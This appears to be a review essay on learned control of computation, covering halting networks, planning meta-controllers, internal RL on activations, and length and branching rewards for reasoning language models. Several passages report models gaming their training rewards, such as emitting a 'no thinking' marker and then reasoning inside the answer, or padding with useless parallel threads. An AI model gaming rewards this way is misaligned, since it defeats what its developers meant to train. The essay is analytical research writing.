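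At each decision, the meta-controller chooses either one reactive step or a short, medium or long plan, which the agent then follows to the end without reconsidering. Every step in the environment subtracts 1 from the reward, and a plan of k steps subtracts another 0.5k for the time spent planning. A ten-step plan therefore reduces the reward by 15, as much as 15 reactive steps would. If both routes reach the goal, planning gives a higher reward when the reactive route is more than 1.5 times as long as the planned one.

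The meta-controller receives an uncertainty score instead of information about the maze or the boxes, because that information could make it as unreliable in an unfamiliar task as the reactive policy. The reactive policy consists of four networks, and in tasks with continuous movements the score is how much their outputs differ. In tasks with a fixed list of moves, it is the entropy of their averaged probabilities, which is high when no move stands out. The meta-controller also receives the distance to the goal and its own previous choice, and it retains its last few inputs.

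The table gives the average time to finish, including planning time.

| Task | Learned switching | Best single option | Always reacting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing three boxes (a small Sokoban) | 24.3 | 44.7 | 133.0 |
| Fetching a key and opening a door | 25.1 | 27.2 | 135.2 |
| Moving a robot arm around obstacles | 12.2 | 30.0 | 132.4 |
| Maze | 19.3 | 24.5 | 56.2 |
| Navigation with continuous movement | 39.6 | 41.2 | 140.8 |

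Switching beat every strategy that used one option throughout, by a wide margin in two of the tasks. Without the uncertainty score, the average time over the five tasks rose from 24.1 to 36.8, and without the memory of earlier observations it rose to 43.5. Labiosa and Hanna suggest that the memory lets the meta-controller detect when the reactive policy has stopped making progress.

The experiment doesn't show that this choice needs reinforcement learning, because each alternative in the main comparison used the same option every time. A hand-written rule that plans whenever the uncertainty score passes a threshold would have been a harder test, though the importance of the memory suggests that a rule based on the current score alone would do worse than the learned controller.

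When planning took more time, the meta-controller planned less often, but its mix of short, medium and long plans hardly changed. Labiosa and Hanna conclude that it had learned when to plan but not how long a plan to make. It did choose far fewer long plans when the environment had random noise, because errors build up while the agent follows a plan without checking it.

In a final experiment on three of the tasks, the reactive policy kept learning from the planner's moves, so each plan provided a good route and also trained the reactive policy. As the uncertainty score fell, the meta-controller planned less, until it relied on the reactive policy alone. The maze agents had shifted the same way, but less.

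### What is chosen, what it costs and what earns reward

| System | What the learned policy chooses | Price of thinking | Reward that trains these choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thinker | What to imagine, when to reset, and the real move | None, as the amount is fixed | The game's reward |
| Jensen and colleagues | Whether to simulate, and the real move | 120 ms of a 20-second episode | Goals reached before time runs out |
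| *When to Plan* | Whether to react or plan, and how far ahead | 0.5 per planned step | Total time, including planning |

The designers set the penalty for planning in *When to Plan* by hand, as in the earlier meta-controllers. They chose 0.5 so that planning would be neither almost unpenalized nor too slow to be useful. In the maze, the designers set only how long a simulation takes, and the reward lost by simulating depends on how well the agent is doing. This works only if the time limit restricts how much reward the agent can collect. A system with no deadline would have no reason to stop thinking unless someone added a penalty.

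Sharing a reward also changes what training reinforces. MCTSnet's training reinforced search choices that improved its prediction, regardless of what happened afterwards in the environment. In Thinker, an imagined move is reinforced only through the real rewards that follow it, so internal and external actions are trained toward the same goal. The same is true of the maze agent's decision to simulate. The meta-controller in *When to Plan* never picks an external move, but its reward depends on how quickly the whole system reaches a goal in its environment.

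## Can a controller act on a network's depth and activations?

The agents in *When to Plan*, Thinker and the maze task could all use a planner or a world model. A controller can also act on the network it belongs to, without simulating a world. It can rerun layers, skip some of them, or change the activations passed between them.

### Halting and layer skipping before 2025

Alex Graves's adaptive computation time adds a halting unit to a recurrent network. *Learning When to Think* (Salla and Stepputtis, 2026) reports that Graves trained the unit on the task loss plus a penalty for extra steps. PonderNet (2021) learns a probability of stopping at each step, and a second training term keeps these probabilities close to a preset distribution.

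Neither method needs reinforcement learning, although stopping is a discrete choice. PonderNet can run all the steps during training and average their losses, weighting each loss by the probability of stopping at that step. This average is differentiable, so ordinary gradient descent can train the whole network.

Skipping layers is harder because there are too many combinations of layers to average over. A network with 50 optional layers has 2^50 combinations, more than a quadrillion. Two image-recognition systems from 2018, SkipNet and BlockDrop, trained their skipping policies with reinforcement learning, which needs only a sample of these combinations. BlockDrop's reward was highest when the network recognised an image correctly with few layers.

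### How the Hierarchical Reasoning Model learns to halt

*Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents a model that solves grid puzzles, including Sudoku, mazes and the abstract pattern puzzles of the ARC-AGI benchmark. The model consists of two small recurrent networks, one of which updates only after the other has run for several steps. It has 27 million weights and learned each kind of puzzle from about 1,000 examples.

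It works in segments, usually up to 16. Each segment starts from the internal state where the previous one ended and produces a complete answer. A small output layer then estimates two values between 0 and 1, one for halting and one for continuing.

Wang and colleagues train these estimates with Q-learning, a reinforcement-learning method that learns how much reward to expect from each action if the system acts as well as possible afterwards. Halting earns 1 if the whole answer is correct and 0 if it isn't. Continuing earns nothing by itself. The training targets are therefore:

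- Halt: 1 if the current answer is correct, otherwise 0.
- Continue: max(Q_halt, Q_continue), using the estimates after the next segment.

Suppose the answer is wrong after segment 3, and the estimates after segment 4 are 0.7 for halting and 0.4 for continuing. Training then moves the segment 3 estimates towards 0 for halting and 0.7 for continuing. The model halts when its estimate for halting is higher than its estimate for continuing. On some training puzzles, it must first run a randomly drawn minimum number of segments, so that it also trains on longer runs.

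This is a meta-level decision process with no penalty for computation. A correct answer gets the same reward after 16 segments as after one, so the only reason to stop early is that another segment might make a correct answer wrong. If the answer is correct and stable, the values of stopping and continuing should be almost equal, and small errors in the estimates then determine whether the model stops. *CosmicFish-HRM* (2026) describes a small language model with a similar mechanism. When that model is in use, its developers add 0.35 to the halting score, which in effect supplies the computation penalty missing from the reward.

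### What the halting contributes

Wang and colleagues reported that adaptive halting gave nearly the same Sudoku accuracy as a fixed number of segments while using far fewer segments on average. But Ge, Liao and Poggio (2025) point out in *Hierarchical Reasoning Models* that the released code almost always ignores the halting estimates during testing and runs every segment. When they turned the learned halting on for testing, it didn't improve accuracy, and running the maximum number of segments worked best. Halting could still save computation, since a trained model could solve some Sudokus in as few as two to four segments.

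In HRM, repeated refinement matters much more than choosing when to stop. ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* reports that raising the limit during training from one segment to two increased accuracy by 13 percentage points, and raising it from one to eight doubled accuracy. Learned halting beat a fixed 16 segments by only a few points. An ordinary transformer of the same size, trained with the same loop, came within about five points of HRM's two-network design.

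Refinement also helped mainly through training. When answering after a single segment, a model trained with up to 16 segments scored over 15 points higher than a model trained with only one.

*Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) explains that when the model halts on a puzzle during training, the training program replaces that puzzle with a new one. On Sudoku the model used fewer than two segments per puzzle on average, so it got through more than eight times as many puzzles as it would have by running all 16 segments on each. Without halting, the paper's own model was significantly less accurate on new puzzles, probably because it spent too long training on the same examples. Halting therefore mostly controls which puzzles the network trains on, and has little effect on how long it runs after training.

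That model, the Tiny Recursive Model, replaces the two networks with a single two-layer one and drops the estimate for continuing, which required an extra pass through the network at each update. The remaining output is trained by ordinary supervised learning to predict whether the current answer is correct, and training moves on to another puzzle when the predicted probability exceeds one half. On a set of very hard Sudokus, the model solved 87.4% with this simpler rule and 86.1% with Q-learning, a difference that Jolicoeur-Martineau does not consider significant. The original model solved 55%, but most of the improvement came from other changes, such as sending gradients through more of the recursion. *Generative Recursive Reasoning* (2026) also reports that the halting estimate works about as well without the estimate for continuing.

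The two rules differ on puzzles that the network will never solve. The predicted correctness stays low, so the simpler rule keeps computing until it reaches the limit. A controller that estimated the value of more computation would stop at once, because more segments wouldn't help. But the original reward had no penalty for computing, so it didn't train the controller to stop early on these puzzles either.

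Later models have kept the supervised version. *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (Glass, Zhang and Swoboda, 2026) merges the two internal states into one. The resulting model solved 3.8 percentage points more of the hard Sudokus than a Tiny Recursive Model using the same amount of computation, but it also runs all 16 segments during testing. The system in *Probabilistic Tiny Recursive Model* (2026) instead uses the halting output as a measure of confidence, to choose among several noisy attempts at a puzzle. Glass and colleagues report that this raises accuracy on the hard Sudokus to 98.75%.

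### Training depth and action together

A halting choice in a Sudoku network affects only its answer. Salla and Stepputtis applied the idea to agents, where stopping early can change which action the agent takes and so what happens next. Their policy turns an observation into a list of 256 numbers, z_0, and refines it up to eight times with the same small block of layers:

z_d = z_{d−1} + MLP(z_{d−1})

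MLP stands for a simple network. The environment gives no new information during these steps. At each depth d, one output gives a probability for every available action and another gives h_d, the probability of stopping there. A third predicts the return, but only to help train the shared layers. The probability of stopping at depth d and taking action a is

p(a, d) = (1 − h_1)·…·(1 − h_{d−1})·h_d·π_d(a)

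where π_d(a) is the action's probability at that depth. Stopping is automatic at depth eight, so h_8 is 1. If h_1 is 0.2 and h_2 is 0.5, the policy stops at depth two with probability 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. PPO then treats the depth and the action as one choice, so a better return than expected reinforces the whole sequence: continuing at depth one, stopping at depth two and taking that action. After training, the policy simply stops at the first depth where h_d exceeds one half.

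As in Thinker, the environment's reward trains both kinds of choice. A separate penalty, proportional to the average depth in the situations the agent has met, acts directly on the stopping probabilities in those situations. Because the penalty doesn't count the computation that later situations will need, it avoids a side effect of Liu and colleagues' system, in which training could favour an action because it led to a situation that needed less computation.

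Salla and Stepputtis also prove that varying the depth can help. Suppose 10% of situations need eight steps and the rest need one. A policy that recognised the hard situations would do as well as possible with an average of 1.7 steps. If the loss in hard situations shrinks steadily with each step, a schedule that uses the same average but ignores the situation avoids only a tenth of the loss caused by always stopping after one step. The proof assumes that the policy already knows which situations are hard.

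### What happens when refinement steps are removed

The trained policy averaged 3.3 steps across twelve tasks, including robot control, navigation and a language task. On nine tasks, it beat fixed-depth policies tuned for the same eight-step limit. Against the best fixed depth under that limit, it led on seven tasks and trailed on four, but only three of the leads were statistically significant. On four control and robotics tasks, it took 31% to 44% less time per decision than always running eight steps. On the language task, it halved the refinement steps but reduced the time by only 7.8%, because a frozen GPT-2 model did most of the computation before refinement began.

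These results don't show whether the policy uses its steps where they are useful. To test this, Salla and Stepputtis forced about a quarter of decisions, those with the most refinement, to stop after one step, and compared this with doing the same to an equal number of randomly chosen decisions. On the nine tasks where the policy had beaten the fixed-depth version, the targeted cuts lowered reward by 0.0894 on average and the random cuts by 0.0430.

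Much of this difference exists because the targeted cuts remove more computation. On a task where a robot arm picks up a cube, they removed 4.80 steps per decision, compared with 2.47 for the random cuts. When the random cuts removed the same total number of steps, the average difference shrank from 0.0463 to 0.0118. Targeted cuts still did more harm on seven tasks, by 0.0065 to 0.0219, but on four others both kinds of cut did nearly equal harm.

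So the policy takes some of its extra steps in the situations where it relies on them most, but the effect is small. This doesn't show that those situations needed more computation. Training reinforces an action only at the depth where the policy stopped, so the one-step action output is trained little in situations where the policy usually continues, and it may do badly there for that reason alone.

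The policy without learned stopping or the extra return predictions scored 0.421 on the cube task. Adding learned stopping raised the score to 0.472, but also raised the number of steps from one to 3.61. A separately trained policy that always used four steps scored 0.491, so the improvement could come from extra computation alone. Salla and Stepputtis also tried twenty settings of the training penalties on a task where the agent moves between four rooms, and the learned policy did worse than a fixed depth at every setting.

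They also trained the stopping choice in two ways without reinforcing it with the environment's reward. One was Graves's method, and the other predicted whether another step would change the action probabilities. Both produced rewards close to the main method's on most of the seven tasks, but the main method used the fewest steps on all seven. Reinforcing the stopping choice seems to have saved computation more than it improved behaviour.

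### Reinforcement learning on activations

A controller can also change what the layers compute without changing the amount of computation. *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning* (Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues, 2025) presents a method called "internal RL", which uses a pretrained model's activations, the numbers its layers produce for a given input, to control behaviour that lasts for many steps.

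They first trained models to predict the next action in recordings of expert agents. The experts had to visit coloured locations in a set order while avoiding walls and other colours. In one environment the agent moved around a grid, and in the other it controlled each joint of a simulated four-legged robot, the "ant". The recordings included neither rewards nor labels for the current subgoal, such as reaching the blue location.

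The grid-world model nevertheless learned to represent the subgoal. A simple linear classifier could identify it from the activations, with more confidence as the expert's route made it clearer. The researchers then looked for a way to set the subgoal themselves. They changed the residual stream, the list of numbers that each layer reads and adds to, by inserting a linear controller between two layers:

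e ← e + U·e

Here e is the list and U is a matrix that the researchers trained for one subgoal. Switching on the matrices for different subgoals in the right order made the model complete subgoals in new orders and in longer sequences than it had seen in training. This worked best near the middle of the network in both environments.

The next stage found such controllers without labels. Kobayashi and colleagues froze the pretrained model and trained a second network, their "metacontroller", to produce the matrix. At each moment it proposes a short code z̃_t, and a switching unit outputs a number β_t between 0 and 1 that determines how far the code in use moves towards the proposal:

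z_t = β_t·z̃_t + (1 − β_t)·z_{t−1}

Another part of the network turns z_t into the matrix U. The old controller stays in place when β_t is 0, and the new one replaces it when β_t is 1.

This stage is self-supervised, since the only target is the expert's next action. During training the network receives the whole recording, including the expert's later actions, but a penalty limits how much information it can put in the codes. The network learned to encode the next subgoal once and keep that code until the expert reached it, which uses little information. In the ant recordings, β_t was close to 0 most of the time and jumped to almost 1 when the subgoal changed, although the training didn't directly require such sharp switching. When the researchers trained the base model and the controlling network together, the controlling network usually switched only once, at the start, and its switching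 no longer matched the subgoals.

In the last stage, reinforcement learning trains a new policy to replace the part that had access to future activations. The policy receives only past and present activations and picks a code, which stays in use until the switching unit fires. The base model, the switching unit and the part that produces the matrices stay fixed, so training changes only which code the policy picks. The reward is 1 if the agent completes the whole sequence of subgoals and 0 otherwise.

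The test tasks combined subgoals in longer sequences and new orders. Ordinary fine-tuning used GRPO, a standard method that compares the rewards of several attempts, to reinforce the model's individual moves. The pretrained model had about a one-in-a-million chance of completing a task by sampling moves, so GRPO almost never had a success to reinforce. The table shows the outcome after up to a million episodes, which was the same for the grid world and the ant.

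| Method | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Internal RL | High success rate |
| Ordinary fine-tuning of moves | Failed to learn |
| Internal RL with a new code at every step | Started well but failed to improve |
| Internal RL with the base model trained jointly | Stayed near zero |
| CompILE, an earlier method for learning subroutines | Failed to learn |

Picking subgoals makes it easier to succeed by chance and to assign credit. Suppose a task requires four subgoals in order, each chosen from five possibilities and each taking 20 moves. A policy that picks subgoals at random succeeds on average once in 5^4 = 625 attempts, and training has to assign credit to four choices instead of 80 moves. The version that picked a new code at every step lacked the second advantage, which is consistent with its good start and later failure.

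The controlling network had also learned from recordings of more skilled experts than those the base model first imitated. This may have helped, but the version with a new code at every step learned from the same recordings and still failed. A larger limitation is that the tasks divide neatly into subgoals that already appear in the recordings. Kobayashi and colleagues advise caution because the setting is so controlled.

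The codes are internal actions, but they don't allocate computation. The base model runs the same layers at every step whichever code is in use, and the reward doesn't penalize computation. The policy chooses where the agent should go next, so it may have a stronger claim to be an agent than a controller that only chooses when to stop.

### Related methods in language models

Language models usually spend more computation on a problem by writing out more reasoning, but a controller can also change their activations before they write anything. Kobayashi and colleagues suggest using internal RL for language-model reasoning, though they did not test it. *Internalizing LLM Reasoning via Discovery and Replay of Latent Actions* (2026) argues that adding the same change to the activations throughout an answer is a poor compromise, because a change that helps a model explore ideas may hurt when it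 needs to check them. The method in *Dynamic Latent Routing* (2026) learns codes that vary over time, but uses search to train them jointly with the language model. Joint training destroyed the useful codes in Kobayashi and colleagues' navigation tasks, so it isn't clear that their finding about freezing the model carries over to language models.

Hsu and Yao (2026), in *Learning to Refine Hidden States for Reliable LLM Reasoning*, come closer to combining control of depth with control of activations. One controller chooses between zero and three refinement steps, and another chooses the direction and size of each change to the activations h. Policy gradients train both with the reward

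r_t = log p(correct answer | h_{t+1}) − log p(correct answer | h_t) − c

The reward is the gain in log-probability from one step, as in MCTSnet, minus a penalty for computation. The depth controller chooses the depth before the first step, so unlike Salla and Stepputtis's policy, it can't stop early when a refinement goes well. The reward is also only a proxy, because the final answer comes from a mixture of the original activations and a summary of the refinements, not directly from the activations used to compute the reward. However, Hsu and Yao found that the reward and the final answer tended to improve together.

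A two-billion-parameter model with these controllers correctly answered 77.67% of questions about biomedical research papers without worked examples in the prompt. It scored higher than all the general and medical models in the comparison, including some with eight billion parameters. But Hsu and Yao also trained their model to produce the correct answers, so this comparison doesn't show how much the controllers contributed.

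## Do language models learn to manage their own reasoning?

Hsu and Yao's controllers act on hidden activations, but most of the computation that a language model can vary takes the form of text. The model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Each token takes one pass through the network's layers and then becomes part of the input for every later token. Writing a line of working is an internal action because a model that writes 2,000 tokens of working before its answer runs its layers about 2,000 more times than a model that answers at once, and it can use any intermediate result it has written down.

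Reasoning models, which learn through reinforcement learning to write out their working, often write much more than a question needs. Asking them to be brief doesn't reliably help. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) tested prompts asking Qwen3-8B to keep its reasoning to a set number of tokens. The model used 433 tokens when the target was 256 and 735 when the target was 1,024, and its accuracy hardly changed.

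Developers therefore train models to keep their reasoning short. *Think Dense, Not Long* (2026) describes a common reward in which a correct answer of L tokens scores 1 − c·L, where c is a small constant, and a wrong answer scores 0. Unlike the penalty in the meta-level decision process, this length penalty applies only to correct answers. Since a wrong answer scores 0 at any length, the reward doesn't encourage the model to stop early on a question it can't solve.

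Researchers have also tried finer control than a uniform penalty allows. A separate meta-controller can supervise the reasoning, or the model itself can learn to choose how long to think or when to split its reasoning into parallel branches.

### A separate meta-controller

In *MetaCtrl*, Wen, Han and colleagues (2026) kept the reasoning model frozen and trained a second language model of four billion parameters to supervise it. When the reasoning model pauses at the end of a paragraph, this meta-controller reads the problem and the work so far, then picks one of four actions.

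- Continue adds nothing.
- Fast think adds a sentence asking for only the essential steps.
- Skip think adds a sentence asking for the minimum reasoning needed to reach the answer.
- Stop think asks for a brief conclusion and then ends the reasoning.

The meta-controller trained on 7,500 mathematics problems, with eight attempts at a time on the same problem. The reward for an attempt of length L is

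R = 1 + 0.5·(L_max − L)/(L_max − L_min) if the answer is right, and −1 if it is wrong

where L_max and L_min are the longest and shortest correct attempts at that problem. Correct attempts of 1,000, 2,000 and 3,000 tokens earn 1.5, 1.25 and 1. Attempts of 1,000, 1,010 and 1,020 tokens would earn the same, so there is no fixed penalty per token. GRPO reinforces every choice in an attempt equally, so it is as blunt as plain REINFORCE about which choice mattered.

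The table shows average results on four sets of mathematics and science questions. One of the four sets differs between the first two rows and the last two.

| Reasoner | Accuracy alone | Accuracy with MetaCtrl | Change in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (used in training) | 53.3% | 59.0% | −47.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 62.3% | 62.1% | −45.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 67.0% | 70.5% | −50.0% |
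| Qwen3-14B | 71.0% | 74.1% | −53.7% |

The meta-controller had never worked with the last three reasoners, so it transfers well to new reasoners. It also transfers to programming, where the 7B reasoner solved 42.3% of coding problems instead of 38.4% and used 72% fewer tokens. When both models shared one graphics processor, the average time per question fell by 57%.

The gains in accuracy are less certain than the savings. On AIME 2024, a competition with 30 problems, the rise from 50.0% to 56.7% amounts to two problems. In these tests, the reasoner also always generated its most probable next token, which can trap a model in repetition. The meta-controller may therefore have improved accuracy partly by ending loops that random sampling would have avoided.

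Across twelve combinations of reasoner and test, the trained meta-controller chose "continue" 61.9% to 86.8% of the time and "stop think" only 1.5% to 7.8%. Reinforcement learning mostly taught it to interfere less. On the hardest of five levels in MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style problems, the untrained meta-controller chose "fast think" 86.9% of the time and "continue" 0.6%. After training, it chose "fast think" 7.6% of the time and "continue" 77.2%. During training, the average reasoning length grew from about 1,100 to 1,550 tokens, and accuracy on the validation problems rose from about 79% to 87%.

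The meta-controller's choices followed difficulty to some extent. From the easiest level of MATH-500 to the hardest, "continue" rose from 65.8% to 77.2% of choices and "stop think" fell from 15.0% to 5.0%. Part of that fall may be because a problem needs at most one stop, which makes up a smaller share of the choices in a longer run. Difficulty doesn't explain the differences between tests. The meta-controller intervened at 31% to 38% of pauses on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard graduate-level science questions, but only 13% to 21% on AIME 2024.

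When Wen and colleagues used large general-purpose models as meta-controllers without training them for the job, these models also chose "continue" more often on harder problems. However, they evidently intervened less well than the trained meta-controller, which reached 88.0% on MATH-500, compared with 84.6% for the most accurate untrained model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash.

### Choosing a mode before thinking

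Kassenaar, Yang and François-Lavet (2026), whose *Learning When to Think* shares its main title with Salla and Stepputtis's paper, used no second network. They trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters to start each response with one of three words: NoThink, Short or Long. The word is an ordinary token, so GRPO trains it along with the rest of the response. A correct answer with L further tokens earns a reward that depends on the word:

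- NoThink: 1.3 × 0.99984^L
- Short: 1.2 × 0.99994^L
- Long: 1

A wrong answer earns 0, and a response without one of the words earns −0.5. NoThink gives the highest reward up to about 800 tokens, Short from there to about 3,000, and Long beyond that. During training, a NoThink answer that runs past 1,024 tokens or a Short answer that runs past 3,000 counts as wrong.

The hard limits were added after an earlier attempt failed. In that attempt, the model could choose only Short or Long, without limits, on a number puzzle much like the Game of 24. Within 30 to 50 training steps, it was choosing the same word every time. Even when that word was Short, it wrote about 1,000 tokens, as many as under Long. The puzzle gave the model nothing to learn from, because correct solutions took only about 300 tokens and extra tokens didn't fix the incorrect ones.

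*Thinking-Based Non-Thinking* (2026) describes the same loophole in models that choose between thinking and not thinking. If correct answers without thinking are rewarded more, a model can output the marker for "no thinking" and then reason inside the answer. A length limit prevents this, but legitimate answers to complex questions can also exceed a single low limit. The paper's method therefore sets a separate limit for each question, based on the length of the written solution when the model does think.

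The model can also settle too early on one word and rarely choose the others, a problem Williams warned of with REINFORCE. Kassenaar and colleagues forced some attempts into each mode early in training and added a term that pushed each mode's share towards one third. The final split was about 20% NoThink, 32% Short and 47% Long. They reduced the balancing term to zero by step 85 of 90, so only five steps tested whether the split would last without it.

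On MATH-500, accuracy fell from 79.6% for the original model to 78.2%, while the average response shrank from 4,796 to 2,811 tokens. The model chose Long more often at each higher level of difficulty, although it never received the difficulty labels.

To test whether the choice was useful, Kassenaar and colleagues also trained models that always used one mode, and calculated how many tokens a fixed level of effort would need to reach the same accuracy. Shorter answers alone wouldn't show this, since a model trained to be brief everywhere would also save tokens.

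| Test | Tokens saved against the original model | Tokens saved against fixed effort |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school word problems) | 76% | 44% |
| MATH-500 | 41% | 21% |
| AIME 2024 and 2025 | 12% | About none |

The last column better measures the choice itself. It shows a benefit on the first two tests, one of which was new to the model, but none on AIME, where almost every problem needs long reasoning. These results come from one small model trained only on mathematics.

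### Splitting the reasoning into branches

Branching can save time even when it saves no tokens. Lian, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *ThreadWeaver*, trained a version of Qwen3-8B that can open a parallel block in the middle of its reasoning. The model writes a short outline of each subtask, and the program runs a separate thread for each one. The threads can't read each other's text. When they finish, the main line of reasoning continues with all their results in its input. The model chooses when to branch, how many threads to start and what each should do.

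It first learned the format from 959 solutions that GPT-5 had rewritten, then from 17,491 correct solutions of its own. A variant of GRPO followed, with this reward for a correct answer:

R = 1 + min(0.5·η, 0.2), where η = 1 − L_longest/L_total

L_total counts every token, and L_longest counts only those on the longest path from start to finish, which determines the wait. A correct solution with 20,000 tokens, 15,000 of them on the longest path, has η = 0.25 and receives a reward of 1.125, while a wrong answer receives no reward.

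The model averaged 71.9% on six mathematics tests, compared with 72.2% for a model given the same reinforcement learning without branching. The average length of the longest path fell from 15,100 to 13,200 tokens. In a timed trial on 50 problems, branching across four graphics processors was only 1.14 times as fast as ordinary reasoning on one.

The bonus can reward useless branching, because η compares a solution with itself and not with a solution that doesn't branch. If a model adds a useless 5,000-token thread alongside part of a 10,000-token solution, the longest path stays at 10,000 tokens but η rises from 0 to 0.33. Lian and colleagues discuss this risk and report no clear evidence of it, which they credit to the good starting examples, a limit on total tokens and the small, capped bonus. However, they show a solution in which two threads made the same calculation. On AIME 2025, total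 length was 1.18 times the longest path, but the model was only 1.03 times as fast as the one without branching.

A change to the training method produced something closer to padding. Standard GRPO divides the differences between rewards by the rewards' standard deviation. If two attempts are both right and earn 1.00 and 1.01, this division makes the 0.01 gap count as much as the gap between a right answer and a wrong one. Kassenaar and colleagues removed the division for this reason. Lian and colleagues did the same and measured the effect on AIME 2024.

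| Training | Accuracy | Total tokens | Longest path |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the division | 74.8% | 30,100 | 18,700 |
| Without it | 79.9% | 21,100 | 16,900 |

With the division, the model wrote far more parallel text and yet took longer to finish.

Reinforcement learning may have added little to the branching. In the solutions that the model imitated, total length averaged 1.22 times the longest path. After reinforcement learning, the ratio was 1.25 on AIME 2024, though the two figures come from different problems. The effect on accuracy was clearer, as it rose from 74.0% to 79.9%. *Learning Adaptive Parallel Reasoning with Language Models* (2025) had used the same order of training. Its model first imitated a hand-written solver that started and merged threads, and reinforcement learning then refined when and how widely the model branched.

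The Chinese developer Moonshot trained its Kimi K2.5 model to divide work on a larger scale. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning taught the model to direct up to 100 sub-agents, and that a measure called "critical steps" discouraged parallel work that saved no time. Moonshot hasn't published enough detail for others to repeat the training. *SwarmBench* (2026) found that Kimi K2.5 ran more sub-agents at once than any other model tested, but saved no more time than Claude Sonnet 4.6. Sub-agents can use tools as well as think, so some of the model's choices about how to divide work lead directly to external actions.

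### Sharing a budget among several questions

MetaCtrl and the three-mode model handle one question at a time, so thinking longer about one never takes tokens away from another. *Thinking Hard, Not Smart* (Fan, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested seven reasoning models, including two versions of DeepSeek-V4, on mathematics exams of 5, 10 or 20 questions, with a single token budget shared by all the questions in an exam. The models could answer the questions in any order and skip any of them. The table shows how strongly the number of tokens used on a question correlated with three of the question's features.

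| Questions in the exam | Later position | Difficulty | Points on offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | −0.17 | 0.33 | 0.00 |
| 10 | −0.38 | 0.26 | 0.04 |
| 20 | −0.48 | 0.11 | 0.11 |

The models mostly worked through the questions in order and ran short of budget before the end. DeepSeek-V4 Flash did substantial work on an average of 4.5 questions out of 10, and 4.7 out of 20. When prompted to plan their budget, the models spread their effort more evenly but didn't direct it towards the more valuable questions.

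Fan and colleagues conclude that difficulty affects effort only once a model is working on a question, citing the falling correlation between effort and difficulty. A simpler possible explanation for the fall is that in the longest exams, the models wrote no reasoning for about half of the questions, so those questions got zero effort whatever their difficulty. The models' effort also barely changed with the points a question was worth, which is harder to dismiss. A model that weighed the value of computation across questions would put more effort into a 15-point question than into an equally hard 1-point question.

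*To Think or Not to Think* (2026) found that the usual policy of giving harder questions more tokens may not direct them to the questions where longer reasoning raises accuracy. A question can be so hard for a model that more reasoning doesn't help, as with the unsolved number puzzles of Kassenaar and colleagues.

### When length penalties backfire

A length penalty can make a model stop early on questions that need long reasoning, and average accuracy can hide this. *StartLux-Decision* (2026) describes a four-billion-parameter model that writes out its reasoning before making a decision. The penalty applies only when the reasoning exceeds a set budget. With a budget of 2,048 tokens, overall accuracy on one test fell from 60.4% to 59.2%. Accuracy rose by 2.5 points on questions where the model had previously used fewer than 512 tokens, but fell by 5.9 points where it had used 2,048 to 4,095.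 A budget of 512 tokens reduced overall accuracy to 52.9%. The developers chose a budget of 3,072 tokens, though accuracy still fell by 4.2 points on the questions that had previously taken 2,048 to 4,095 tokens.

MetaCtrl shows that the size of the bonus also matters. Suppose a long attempt would certainly be right and earn 1. An attempt cut to the shortest length earns 1.5 if it is right, which has probability p, and −1 if it is wrong. Its average reward is 1.5p − (1 − p), which is more than 1 when p is above 0.8. The reward therefore favours the shortest answer even if it lowers accuracy by up to a fifth. With a bonus of 1 instead of 0.5, that limit rises to a third. When Wen and colleagues doubled the bonus, accuracy fell below that of the unsupervised reasoner on four of five tests, including a drop from 50.0% to 30.7% on AIME 2024.

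*Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (2026) tested penalties on the length of wrong answers, combined with a bonus for short correct ones. Every penalty tested eventually caused a collapse, in which the reasoning almost disappeared and accuracy dropped. Even a penalty 30 times weaker than the bonus caused one within 800 training steps. A run with only the bonus still had 84.4% accuracy after 1,200 steps while using 59% fewer tokens.

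A likely reason is that when every attempt at a question is wrong, their rewards differ only because of length. Training then reinforces the shortest wrong attempt, and the habit of answering briefly can spread to questions the model could have solved. If GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, shrinking the length penalty doesn't help, because the division restores the differences to full size.

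*RecGPT-Mobile-V2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a related problem in a model that suggests search queries. A short output may mean that the user's intention was obvious, or that the model guessed a popular query without using the input. A plain length penalty rewards both. When the penalty continued, the model stopped reasoning before it had learned to base its suggestions on the input without reasoning first.

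In *To Think or Not to Think*, a reward for brevity at first shortened a model's reasoning without making it less accurate, but the average length rose again later in training, mainly because wrong answers grew longer. A reward for longer reasoning produced more text, but the extra text increasingly repeated earlier steps.

### What developers disclose

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google let programmers choose an effort level for their reasoning models, but the length of the reasoning on each question still depends on what the model generates. These companies have published little about the rewards used to train the models for these settings. Reports on some other models give more detail, and two from 2026 describe penalties that depend on how often the model already solves a question.

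*Intern-S2-Preview* (2026) penalizes long outputs on a question only once the model answers it correctly often enough. Until then, the model can explore at any length. Rewards during training were similar with and without the penalty, but outputs were shorter with it.

*Apriel-Reasoner* (2026) multiplies the length penalty for correct answers by s^γ, where s is the share of attempts that succeed and γ is a constant. With γ = 1, a question that the model solves 10% of the time carries 10% of the full penalty. Wrong answers are penalized too, but both penalties apply only in a zone just below the maximum length. A failed attempt short enough to avoid that zone gains nothing by getting shorter, which reduces the risk of the collapses reported in *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes*.

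## Does it matter that the training is reinforcement learning?

The main reason to suspect that a meta-controller is a kind of agent is that it usually learns from reward. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes reinforcement learning as training through goal-seeking behaviour. It defines a goal-directed system as one that prefers some outcomes in its environment to others, as a chess program prefers winning to losing. A classifier that learns only to give the correct labels a high probability has no such preference, though it acquires one if its designers give one class double weight.

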